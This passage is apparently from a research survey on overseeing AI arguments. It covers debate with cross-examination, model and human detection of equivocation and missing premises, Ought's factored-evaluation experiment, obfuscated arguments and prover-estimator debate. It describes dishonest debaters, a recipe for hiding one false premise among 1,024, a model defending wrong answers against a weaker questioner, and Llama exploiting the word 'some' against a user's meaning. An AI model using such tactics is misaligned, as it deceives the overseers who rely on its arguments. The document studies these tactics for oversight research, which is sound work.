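When asked what a term meant, an arguer who already knows which premise is under attack can choose the answer that protects it. The OpenAI team therefore let debaters question a copy of their opponent, taken just after the opponent wrote the claim in question. The copy has not seen the objection, so it can't tell which meaning will be convenient. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters. A debater may ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful.

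For a language model, a copy is just another run from the same point in the text. An overseer could ask several copies, "In S1, does 'safer' mean fewer side effects or less overall risk?" and act on the result:

- If they say "fewer side effects", the overseer challenges the step from S1 to C.
- If they say "less overall risk", the overseer challenges the step from P1 to S1.
- If they disagree, the overseer has evidence that the argument has no settled meaning.
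- If they won't answer even after the overseer rephrases the question, S1 is too unclear to support anything.

In the debate about primes, the dishonest debater was asked to define "between 5 and 10" in symbols and chose "greater than 5 and at most 10". This definition made the claim that the range contains two primes false. If the debater had included 5, the honest side would have attacked the addition instead.

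Asking several copies of the arguer the same question makes it hard to leave a term's meaning open. If each copy picked one of two meanings at random, ten answers would include both 99.8% of the time. To avoid contradicting itself, the arguer must settle on one meaning in advance and keep to it, and then one part of the argument fails. But a careless arguer can also give inconsistent answers and look dishonest. A model that gives an odd answer one time in ten has about a 65% chance of giving at least one in ten answers. An overseer should therefore look at all ten answers, not just the one an opponent selects.

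Cross-examination should matter most when a term stands for something too large to define in the space available. Barnes and Christiano consider a long computation whose intermediate states are too big for the judge to read. A dishonest debater claims a false final result and describes the midpoint state only loosely. A huge number of exact states may fit that description, so the honest debater can't tell which half of the computation to attack. But the correct midpoint state must differ in at least one digit from any state that would lead to the false result. The honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater about one such digit, and the answer shows which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano proved that, in an idealized version of debate, cross-examination expands the class of problems a judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP.

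A rule that anyone who speaks ambiguously loses would also make honest arguers lose. Each side in these debates had about 250 characters per argument, and explaining a concept precisely to someone new to it often takes far more. Any method that breaks an argument into small pieces also removes context that would have made the meaning clear. The debaters found that even plain phrases had several reasonable readings. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the volume of ice below the waterline or to the displacement caused by the iceberg's weight, and "weight" had two slightly different meanings because air holds the iceberg up a little. An honest debater who used the phrase would gain nothing from its ambiguity. The overseer should therefore ask whether the argument works on some single reading, even if its wording allows several.

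The evidence that cross-examination works is thin. Barnes and Christiano thought it promising in several practical examples, but they did not report how often it led judges to the right answer. They worried that a debater might evade it, and suspected that the game has no stable best strategy, which could make training unpredictable. Cross-examination also doesn't help with long arguments whose flaw nobody can locate, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats as a separate problem.

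Vague terms are a further difficulty. An overseer deciding whether to fund a drug might find that ten copies of an honest model put the threshold for "substantial" anywhere from 10% to 30%. None of them is lying, because the model has no fixed threshold. The overseer learns from their different answers that the word is vague, but still has to decide whether to fund the drug.

Asking what a word means in general is no substitute for asking how it is used in the argument. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible, but to comply when a user asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B handed over only one object. Yet when asked what the user wanted, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one. A model can therefore give the normal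 meaning of a word when asked and still act on a different one when that suits its goal.

### How well models detect equivocation

These remedies all depend on somebody suspecting the right word, and an overseer might hope that another model could do that. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, give separate scores for equivocation. They collected 502 joke questions from a Reddit forum for bad science and asked nine models to name the fallacies in them. On average the models recognized 67% of the equivocations:

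| Model | Equivocations recognized |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84% |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 60% |
| o3-mini | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 | 58% |
| Grok-2 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51% |

These scores probably overstate how well the models detect equivocation. A model could name several fallacies per joke and got credit if equivocation was among them, so longer lists had an advantage. The equivocation in the jokes is also much more obvious than the shift in the meaning of "safer". In one joke, a doctor tells a couple that they are going to have a "sun", and the writer asks how to harness its energy.

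When Xu and colleagues mixed 502 sound sentences in with the fallacies, the models caught almost all the fallacies but also wrongly flagged many of the sound sentences. Claude 3.7, for example, flagged the advice that beginners should start on a flat board as too general. Reasoning models were better at naming fallacies but raised more false alarms. An overseer using such an auditor would have to reread many good premises.

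Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured in *Truth or Sophistry?* whether equivocation can mislead a model. They selected factual questions that a model had answered correctly and on which it had resisted a false claim stated without argument, then presented up to three fallacious arguments for that claim. With equivocal arguments, DeepSeek-V3 avoided the wrong answer 87% of the time and GPT-4 80%. Llama-3.1-405B avoided it only 29% of the time, though it averaged 77% across all ten fallacies in the study. The Llama models did worse on equivocation than on any other fallacy.

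The arguments also relied on invented facts, so a model that was persuaded may have believed those facts rather than been misled by the wordplay. A model that was not persuaded may simply have remembered the answer. Memory offers no such protection on the questions an overseer usually faces, because nobody knows the answers yet.

All these scores are for models from early 2025 or before, and current models may do much better. Work on newer models has mostly tested other fallacies, or fallacies in general. In *ArgBench* (2026), the best fallacy-detection score among a range of models was 0.514 on textbook-style examples and 0.126 on American election debates. *Follow My Lead* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 3.4% to 20.7% for several models from turning the description of each fallacy into a series of yes-or-no questions. But it used only one example of each of 232 fallacies,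 far too few to measure how well models detect equivocation.

A high score would also be hard to interpret. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, note that benchmarks rarely include good arguments that look like fallacies. For example, a climate argument that cites a climatologist has the same pattern as one that cites a talk-show host. They wrote good counterparts for eight kinds of fallacy, not including equivocation. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 38% of these counterparts as fallacious, compared with 24% of the benchmark's own sound examples. A smaller model trained on the benchmark flagged 59%, compared with 17%.

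The size of the gap depends on the prompt. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which fallacy it contained, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the new arguments less often than the benchmark's own. Their stronger evidence is that detectors given a sound argument tended to report the fallacy whose pattern it shared, and almost never an unrelated one they were checking for. By analogy, a model might flag equivocation whenever a word has two familiar senses, whether or not the argument depends on both. A fair test would include a version of the hospital argument with evidence that B both causes fewer side effects and carries less overall risk, so that "safer" is just as ambiguous but the case for switching is good.

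Explicit premises did not make fallacies easier to classify in the one direct comparison. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu et al., 2024) tested seven ways of prompting models to classify fallacies. The lowest-ranked method had the model extract the premises and conclusion and ask whether the premises entailed the conclusion before naming the fallacy. The models were GPT-4 and weaker ones, and the task was to name the fallacy, not to find the faulty line. Still, the result fits the structure of X1 and X2, because a model that lists the premises and then asks whether the conclusion follows can read an ambiguous word in the sense that makes the inference valid.

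Even a perfect detector could get a poor score, because people disagree about which label applies. Glockner and colleagues found that their annotators treated "ambiguity" and "false equivalence" as interchangeable more often than any other pair of labels. In the vaccine case, one can say that "spike protein" has two meanings or that the argument wrongly assumes two proteins are alike. An overseer doesn't need to choose between these descriptions, as long as the audit identifies both proteins.

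## Splitting an argument among judges who each see one step

Someone has to compare two steps to notice that "safer" has changed its meaning, which is hard when an argument has hundreds of steps because no one can keep them all in mind. Factored cognition divides a large piece of thinking into small pieces that separate people, or separate copies of a model, can each handle. Factored evaluation applies this to an existing argument by giving each step to a judge who sees only that step and combining the verdicts with a fixed rule.

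For the hospital argument, one judge would read P1 and S1 and say how well P1 supports S1. Another would read S1, P2, P3 and C, take the premises as true, and say whether C follows.

Each judge reads only a few lines, however long the argument is. Suppose every conclusion rests on four premises, each of those rests on four more, and so on for five levels. The resulting tree has 341 steps and 1,024 leaves, enough text for a short book, but each of the 341 judges reads only five sentences. An overseer who could never follow the whole argument could still decide whether to accept it. This works only if a judge can assess a step without the rest of the argument, and if every bad argument contains a step that looks bad on its own.

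### Ought's movie-review experiment

Ought, a research organization that worked on factored cognition, published a test of the idea in January 2020. In each trial, an expert (an Ought employee who had read the whole text) wrote a claim about a Roger Ebert movie review. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false. One claim was that a film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes from the review. A second expert picked quotes to undermine each step.

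The judges had not read the review. Some saw the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with up to 200 characters of quotes for it and 200 against. The leaves of the argument tree were quotes, so the judges did not have to question them and only had to assess whether each step was good. At least four judges rated every step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

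Ought analyzed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with an average of 4.2 steps each. For comparison, it asked judges about each claim with no evidence (depth 0) and with quotes but no subclaims (depth 1). It collected 2,722 judgments in total.

| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone (depth 0) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotes (depth 1) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
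| The claim, subclaims and quotes (depth 2) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted. Precision was perfect at depth 0, but this means little because the procedure accepted only two claims. At depth 2 it accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 0.69. This is a modest result, since rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of about 0.51.

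Even that figure is inflated, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth. The settings were the weight given to the most skeptical judges and the pass mark. At depth 2, the best combination took roughly the lowest of the judges' estimates for a step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. With the median estimate and a pass mark of 75%, accuracy fell to 0.55. The results also don't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1, and some of the depth-2 judges had more text to work from.

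The settings mattered so much because judges who read the same few lines disagreed widely. They also tended to believe what they read, so the average estimate for most steps was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Averaging the judges would therefore have let more false claims through than relying on the skeptics did.

### What the judges missed

To study the errors, Ought used a less extreme setting, under which 9 false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. For 8 of those 9 false claims, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

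One of these claims was that the reviewer of a film that China had banned was glad that the film's political statement had reached the world despite the ban. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. None of these subclaims is that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the *political statement*, though together they seem to imply it. The reviewer was actually excited that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history.

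The rules of argument mapping would probably not have caught this either. Every important term in the claim (the politics, the excitement, the spread and the ban) also appears in the subclaims, but the link between the excitement and the politics is missing.

The second expert could see that nothing in the evidence connected the reviewer's pleasure to the film's politics, but had no way to tell the judges. No quote could show this, because reviewers don't list the opinions they don't hold. A quote praising the film's artistry would not have been enough, since a reviewer can welcome a film for both its art and its politics. Ought proposed letting the second expert write rebuttals as claims supported by quotes, but had not yet tried it.

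Some true claims, 12 in all, also failed when their arguments were split. In half of these, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a review might spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotes would not convey the effect. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed to 8 of the 12 failures.

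The experiment provides little evidence about other kinds of argument. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the trees, and chose claims that suited trees of this size. The judges also had an easier task than most overseers, because the whole source was a one-page review.

### Where an unstated assumption survives the split

The writer of an argument decides which questions the judges receive. Suppose a model supports S1, the claim that B is safer than A, with four subclaims: B causes fewer rashes, fewer headaches and less nausea, and fewer patients stop taking it. Four judges check these against the trial report and find them correct. A fifth judge decides whether they show that B is safer. Only this judge can ask about liver damage, but has little reason to when the list already looks thorough. An overseer could give a sixth judge the conclusion without the premises, ask what it depends on,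 and compare the answer with the model's list.

An assumption can also go unchallenged because no judge sees the evidence against it. Another of Ought's examples concerns the claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes from a review called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe either teenagers or immature adults. Other parts of the review made clear that they were adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quote was enough to show this. In Ought's illustrative figures, a judge who sees only the quotes might put the claim's probability above 60%, while a reader of the whole review would put it below 10%.

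The judges could miss the hospital's unstated premise in the same way. One judge has the trial report, which gives the ages of the trial's patients. Another has the hospital's records, which give the ages of the hospital's patients. Neither can see that the two groups differ. Ambiguous terms are also harder to catch, since each judge can read "safer" in whatever sense fits the step they are judging.

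Some assumptions involve several steps at once. Suppose the model argues that drug B causes fewer side effects than drug A, citing a trial at a low dose, and that B works as well as A, citing a trial at a high dose. Each claim is true of the trial it cites, so two judges who each see one step would pass both. But the argument also assumes that both claims hold at the same dose, which is not part of either step. If B causes fewer side effects only at the low dose and works as well as A only at the high dose, the hospital cannot have both benefits.

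Shared conditions can also make evidence look stronger than it is. A second trial adds much less support for S1 if one laboratory ran both trials with the same faulty equipment, and a judge who sees only one of them can't know that. Someone therefore has to read the steps together, at least to compare their sources, doses and key terms.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate is meant to let a judge who can read only a little evaluate a long argument. In a recursive debate, one side breaks its argument into steps, the opponent picks the step most likely to be wrong, and the two sides break that step down the same way until the judge has a single small question to decide. If the opponent can always find the bad step, the judge can evaluate an argument far longer than anyone could read.

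The OpenAI team behind the iceberg debates found in 2020 that the opponent often can't identify the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano call a long argument obfuscated if both sides know that its conclusion is false but neither can tell which step is wrong. Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Nobody knows the primes, but a computer can quickly prove that they exist, because some tests show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors.

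A dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 is prime from two premises, that it has no factor smaller than X and that it has none larger. For simplicity, we count only the smaller of its two prime factors. The debater chooses X so that this factor is equally likely to be above or below it. The honest debater knows that one premise is false but can't tell which without locating the factor. The dishonest debater can then split each range in two. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 ranges, and 1,023 of the claims about them are true.

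Meanwhile, the honest debater defends the test with a proof that also has many steps. The dishonest debater replies that the proof contains an error that is hard to locate. To a judge who can't follow the mathematics, the two sides seem to be in the same position. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof, so failing to find a flaw means less when finding it would require factoring.

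They also describe a general recipe that leaves fewer clues. To argue for a false claim F, a debater picks a claim A that is equally likely to be true or false, and offers two premises, "A" and "if A, then F". These entail F, and exactly one of them is false. The false one is "if A, then F" when A is true, and "A" otherwise. The debater can then support each premise with two more in a similar way, and keep going. Ten rounds again give 1,024 premises, only one of which is false, so each premise, taken alone, has about a 99.9% chance of being true.

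Listing the premises does not help here, since the false premise is already on the list and nearly every judge will correctly approve the step they see. Adding up the uncertainties does give a warning, because 1,024 premises with an uncertainty of 1 in 1,024 each add up to 100%, while an honest argument of the same length with premises that are each 99.999% likely to be true would total only about 1%. But few overseers could tell whether a premise is 99.9% or 99.999% likely to be true.

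Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying, but they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that an overseer can trust a long argument only if it is small enough for random checking to find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it fail.

### Making the arguer find the error

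Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change which side has to find something. They first published the method in 2025. It gives the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
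4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and this continues until a person can judge the last one directly.

The prover scores if the estimator's probability was wrong in the direction the prover stated, and scores more for a larger error. Suppose a dishonest prover splits the search for RSA-2048's factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. The estimator can't find the factor either, so it gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. The prover will most likely pick an empty range, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover splits that range into ten more, the estimates are off by about one point. To score well, the prover would have to know where the factor is.

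Their theorem guarantees an honest prover a certain minimum average score, whatever the estimator does, as long as the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. It also shows that, for any prover, some estimator with only moderately more computing power can limit the prover's average score to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, so a prover that lies more often scores lower.

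An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims cause only small errors in its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

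The proof trees in this kind of audit are less favorable. When a conclusion needs all of its premises, ρ equals the number of premises, because their uncertainties can add up, as twelve uncertainties of 2% can add up to 24%. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. For the tree with four premises per step and five levels, that is 4⁵, or 1,024. The tree has the same number of leaves, so the method has no advantage over picking leaves at random. If every step would still hold after losing any one of its four premises, ρ would be 2 and the number would be 2⁵, or 32.

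A good argument may lose if it isn't stable, but the limit on dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability, so the method errs toward rejection. The results hold on average over many questions and assume that the final human judgment is correct. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructing it requires the true answers, so training isn't guaranteed to find one. The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability, and it reports no experiments.

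The theorem also assumes a fixed procedure that works out the answer to each claim from the answers to its subclaims. For the hospital, this procedure would have to get from P1 to S1, and any good one would already have to take the patients into account. The method therefore defends against false subclaims, but it cannot check the premise about the patients unless someone lists it.

Experiments in 2026 tested simpler debates, with mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the debate group started well below chance and finished only a little above it. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).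 Among AI judges, debate helped some and seemed to harm others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest why. On programming problems and logic puzzles, a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed. Weak AI judges were right 49.2% of the time after a debate, 57.0% after reading two independent arguments, and 62.1% when the models had worked together to settle their disagreement. But the judges almost always adopted whatever the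 models agreed on, so this last method depends on the models being honest. All three studies scored the judge's final answer, so they don't show how often an opponent exposes a missing premise.

### Checking steps at random

An overseer without a capable opponent can pick steps at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what such checks are worth, using a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If there are J requirements and the schedule violates one of them, a random check finds the violation with probability 1/J. The chance that it escapes n independent checks is

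(1 − 1/J)ⁿ

With 100 requirements, it takes 299 flawless random checks to bring the chance of missing a single violation below 5%. The number exceeds 100 because random draws can pick the same requirement twice. Even an organizer who crossed off each requirement after checking it would need to check 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the violation. Spot checks save a lot of work only when there are many violations. If the schedule broke 20 of the 100 requirements, 14 random checks would be enough.

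Each added check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. The model may cite the wrong record, or the organizer may misread a time. Under the rules that Zhang and colleagues analyze, one failed check ends the review. If each check has a 1% chance of such an error, a schedule with no conflicts is guaranteed only an 82% chance of passing 20 checks and a 5% chance of passing 299.

Random checks work much better when each one tests the whole claim. For example, a quick test of whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly exposes a wrong result at least half the time. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a person who runs this test five times accepts a wrong result at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. Redoing the whole multiplication by hand is exact in principle, but the person might make mistakes, so with the same total effort they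 could accept a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time. The example assumes rates of human error that Zhang and colleagues did not measure.

Free-form questioning has no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 science questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 question it. Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers, and 9% when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defense. In a separate test on harder questions, where Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted without revision 32% of the wrong answers but only 25% of the right ones.

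The guarantee for the schedule depends on a complete list of requirements, which the organizer writes before the model can influence it. Every conflict breaks at least one requirement on the list. If the organizer forgets to require that each room be large enough for its audience, no number of checks will find the session with 200 people in a room for 50. A careful person can list everything that counts as a schedule conflict, but nobody can list every way a drug might turn out to be unsafe. An overseer who spot-checks only P1, P2 and P3 will never find that the trial's patients were younger than the hospital's. Once someone adds the missing premise about age to the list, a single random check has a one-in-four chance of landing on it.

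## How well people spot false and missing premises

To find a premise that isn't on the list, someone has to read the argument and notice the gap. The judges in Ought's experiment often missed such gaps, but each saw only one step. Other researchers have tested people who could read the whole argument.

### What readers of a whole argument notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted faults in arguments about everyday moral questions. They used 400 scenarios, each with a picture and a short description, and had GPT-4V write chains of thought leading to a verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. A second model and two human annotators checked that these chains had no gaps, contradictions or invented details. The team then left some chains clean and altered the rest in one of three ways:

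- **Omission:** they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
- **Contradiction:** they rewrote such a sentence so that it clashed with the rest of the chain.
- **Invented detail:** they added something plausible that was in neither the picture nor the description.

Each of 800 online workers read one chain and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments. They reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with an omission.

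Readers also reported an error in 15.5% of the clean chains, so even 39.4% overstates how many noticed the omission. They didn't have to say what the error was, so a reader who answered "yes" out of general suspicion got credit for an omission they hadn't noticed. If 15.5% of readers would have answered "yes" to any chain, the share of the other 84.5% who noticed the omission was (39.4 − 15.5) / 84.5, or 28%. The same correction gives 63% for contradictions and 60% for invented details.

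False alarms depended heavily on the verdict. For each scenario there was one chain that reached the verdict given in the benchmark and another that reached the opposite verdict. These are the shares of readers who reported an error:

| Chain | Verdict matched the benchmark | Verdict contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

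Some of the 27% may have been right to object. A chain with no gap and no contradiction can reach a wrong verdict only from a false premise. In a moral argument, that premise may be a rule like P3, which a check for invented details would not catch. Readers who rejected the rule had good reason to object, so the 4% is a fairer measure of false alarms. But correcting each column separately gives nearly the same result for omissions, 28% when the verdict was right and 29% when it was wrong. A wrong verdict made readers more likely to report an error, but there is no sign that it made them better at noticing a missing premise.

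Park and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have found some of the deleted sentences too obvious to need stating, like the premise that bachelors are unmarried. The rate at which readers spot important gaps could therefore be higher than the study found. On the other hand, these readers could have used the picture and description in front of them to work out what was missing, whereas a board member reading the hospital argument can't see the trial's patients.

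### Agreement and confident wording

Readers who missed a fault rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 out of 7 and their trust at 3.12. Readers of clean chains gave almost the same ratings, 4.21 and 3.23, while readers who reported a fault gave 3.30 and 1.99. For omissions, 27.5% of readers both missed the fault and gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust, about twice the rate for the other two faults. (An appendix gives 42% and 35%, depending on the verdict, for what seems to be the same measure.)

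The correlation between agreeing with the verdict and reporting an error was −0.29, but it doesn't show which came first. People may have stopped looking for errors because they agreed with the verdict, or they may have found an error and then rejected the verdict. The table is better evidence because the experimenters chose which verdict each reader saw.

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by its conclusion, is a well-known effect of the same kind. In 1983, the psychologists Evans, Barston and Pollard gave students short arguments and asked whether the conclusion had to be true if the premises were. The students accepted these shares of the arguments:

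| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

One of the invalid arguments was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but the premises could also be true if cigarettes were the only addictive things.

The students distinguished valid from invalid arguments much better when the conclusion was unbelievable (a gap of 46 points) than when it was believable (18 points). The traditional explanation is that people examine the logic mainly when they dislike the conclusion. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued instead in 2010 that a believable conclusion makes people readier to say "valid" without affecting how well they can tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Other psychologists have disputed their analysis, but the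 result for omissions in Park's experiment fits their view better than the traditional one.

Park and colleagues suggest that disagreement between a user and a model could signal that an argument needs a closer audit. Their results give reason for caution, because readers were already most suspicious of verdicts they disagreed with. A board that already wants to switch to B is more likely to overlook a gap in an argument for switching, and its agreement would not trigger an audit. The board would do better to give the argument to someone who prefers A.

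People also reported fewer errors when the wording was confident. Park and colleagues wrote the chains in a hedged tone (with words such as "might"), a neutral tone and a confident tone (with words such as "definitely"). Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their agreement and trust barely changed. These rates appear to include clean chains, since they average 46% and the three kinds of faulty chain alone average 58%. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, although the effect was largest for omissions. Deleting words like "clearly" and "obviously" from a list of premises before anyone reads it would be easy, but nobody seems to have tested whether it helps.

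### Why a missing line is hard to notice

An omission leaves no text to examine, unlike a contradiction, which a reader can find by comparing two sentences. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, measured how readily people notice that a list is incomplete, using a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". One group saw the full diagram and divided 100 imagined cars that wouldn't start among the branches. Other groups saw a version without three of the branches.

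Anyone who noticed what was missing should have moved those cars to "all other problems". Students who saw the full diagram put about 8 cars in that branch, so students who saw the shortened one should have put about 47 there, but they put about 14. Experienced mechanics did better, though they increased the number by only about half as much as they should have.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. A model that lists fewer rashes, fewer headaches and less nausea as separate premises could make the case for B look stronger in the same way.

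Later work qualified what the diagram shows about people. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations of the effect:

- **Availability:** causes that aren't on the diagram don't come to mind.
- **Ambiguity:** people put a missing cause under one of the remaining branches, for example by counting a broken starter motor as a battery problem.
- **Credibility:** people assume that the diagram is complete because of where it came from.

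They identified availability as the broad problem, with ambiguity adding to it in some cases. If they are right, telling an overseer that a list may be incomplete won't help much, because the missing item still won't come to mind. A prompt about the subject, such as "who was in the trial?", should work better.

These results suggest that a tidy list of premises could even make a gap harder to notice than loose prose would. They don't establish this, because everyone in the 1978 experiment saw some version of the diagram, and they estimated frequencies rather than judging an argument.

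Unlike missing premises, false premises are on the page, but people can overlook them even when they know better. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. About four in five answered "two", though they knew that Noah built the ark. Later experiments found that people often make this mistake even after a warning that some questions contain errors. Almost nobody is fooled when the question names Nixon instead of Moses, so the false name has to be plausible.

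The question asks for a number, so readers attend to the number and overlook the name. A reader deciding whether to switch drugs may likewise not question P1 if it is a subordinate clause in a long paragraph. In 1988, Brédart and Modolo found that people caught the error far more often when the sentence put the name in focus, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the ark." This finding is some of the best support for listing premises, since a list gives each claim its own sentence. But in 1996, Kamas, Reder and Ayers argued that drawing attention to the suspect word mainly makes people more willing to report an error, whether or not there is one. An overseer who reads a list could therefore challenge more true premises as well as catch more false ones.

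### Layouts that show the steps

If each claim has its own line, software can also display how the claims connect. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested four layouts on 125 undergraduates. Each student saw ten solutions to arithmetic word problems in one layout and judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. In the graph layout, boxes held the quantities, and lines between them showed which result came from which.

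| Layout | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive layouts beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. The three showed no statistically significant differences in overall accuracy, and no two layouts differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time, which is presumably a mistake, but they tested the pairs of layouts separately.

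Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than the average in any layout. The first column therefore mostly measures how often students recognized an error and provides very little information about false alarms. The second column is more informative, because students were unlikely to pick the faulty step out of four to seven steps by guessing.

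Each of the nine errors was of a different type, and one was a missing step. An appendix reports no significant difference between the layouts on any single type. However, each student saw only one solution with a missing step, so there were about 31 answers per layout, and a difference of less than about 20 percentage points would not have been significant. The graph has a real advantage overall, but it is not known whether it helps students find missing steps.

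The experiment also can't isolate the effect of showing which steps support which. The interactive layouts added a summary of the problem, color-coded quantities and a second panel that kept the question in view, and some of them revealed one step at a time. The interactive text had these features but no graph, and it accounted for 7 points of the graph's 12-point lead over plain text. Moreover, a reader can find most arithmetic errors by redoing the sum, but the board can't rerun the trial.

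*When the Chain Breaks* describes ReasonDiag, a program that displays much longer chains, marks possibly faulty steps in red, and draws lines to the steps that depend on them. Sixteen people used it to examine two faulty chains and rated it highly, including 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. But the study had no comparison group and doesn't report how many errors they found. Some participants wanted the program to distinguish missing evidence from contradictory evidence, which an overseer would need to know to act on a flagged step.

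The program's flags were also often wrong. On 13 chains that human annotators had labeled, it found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. The designers accepted more false alarms in order to catch more errors, reasoning that it is easier to dismiss a flag than to search a whole chain. That is sensible as long as users keep checking, but they may check less carefully after dismissing several false alarms.

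### The experiments that come closest

There appears to be no published experiment that varies only whether an argument's premises are listed. The closest ones also changed something else.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) used a format much like the hospital list. A model divided its solution into self-contained steps and labeled the goal, premises and result of each. Readers could click a line to see which earlier lines it depended on. In the study, 37 people used this format and 43 read an ordinary chain of thought. Each person checked four arithmetic solutions, two of which were wrong.

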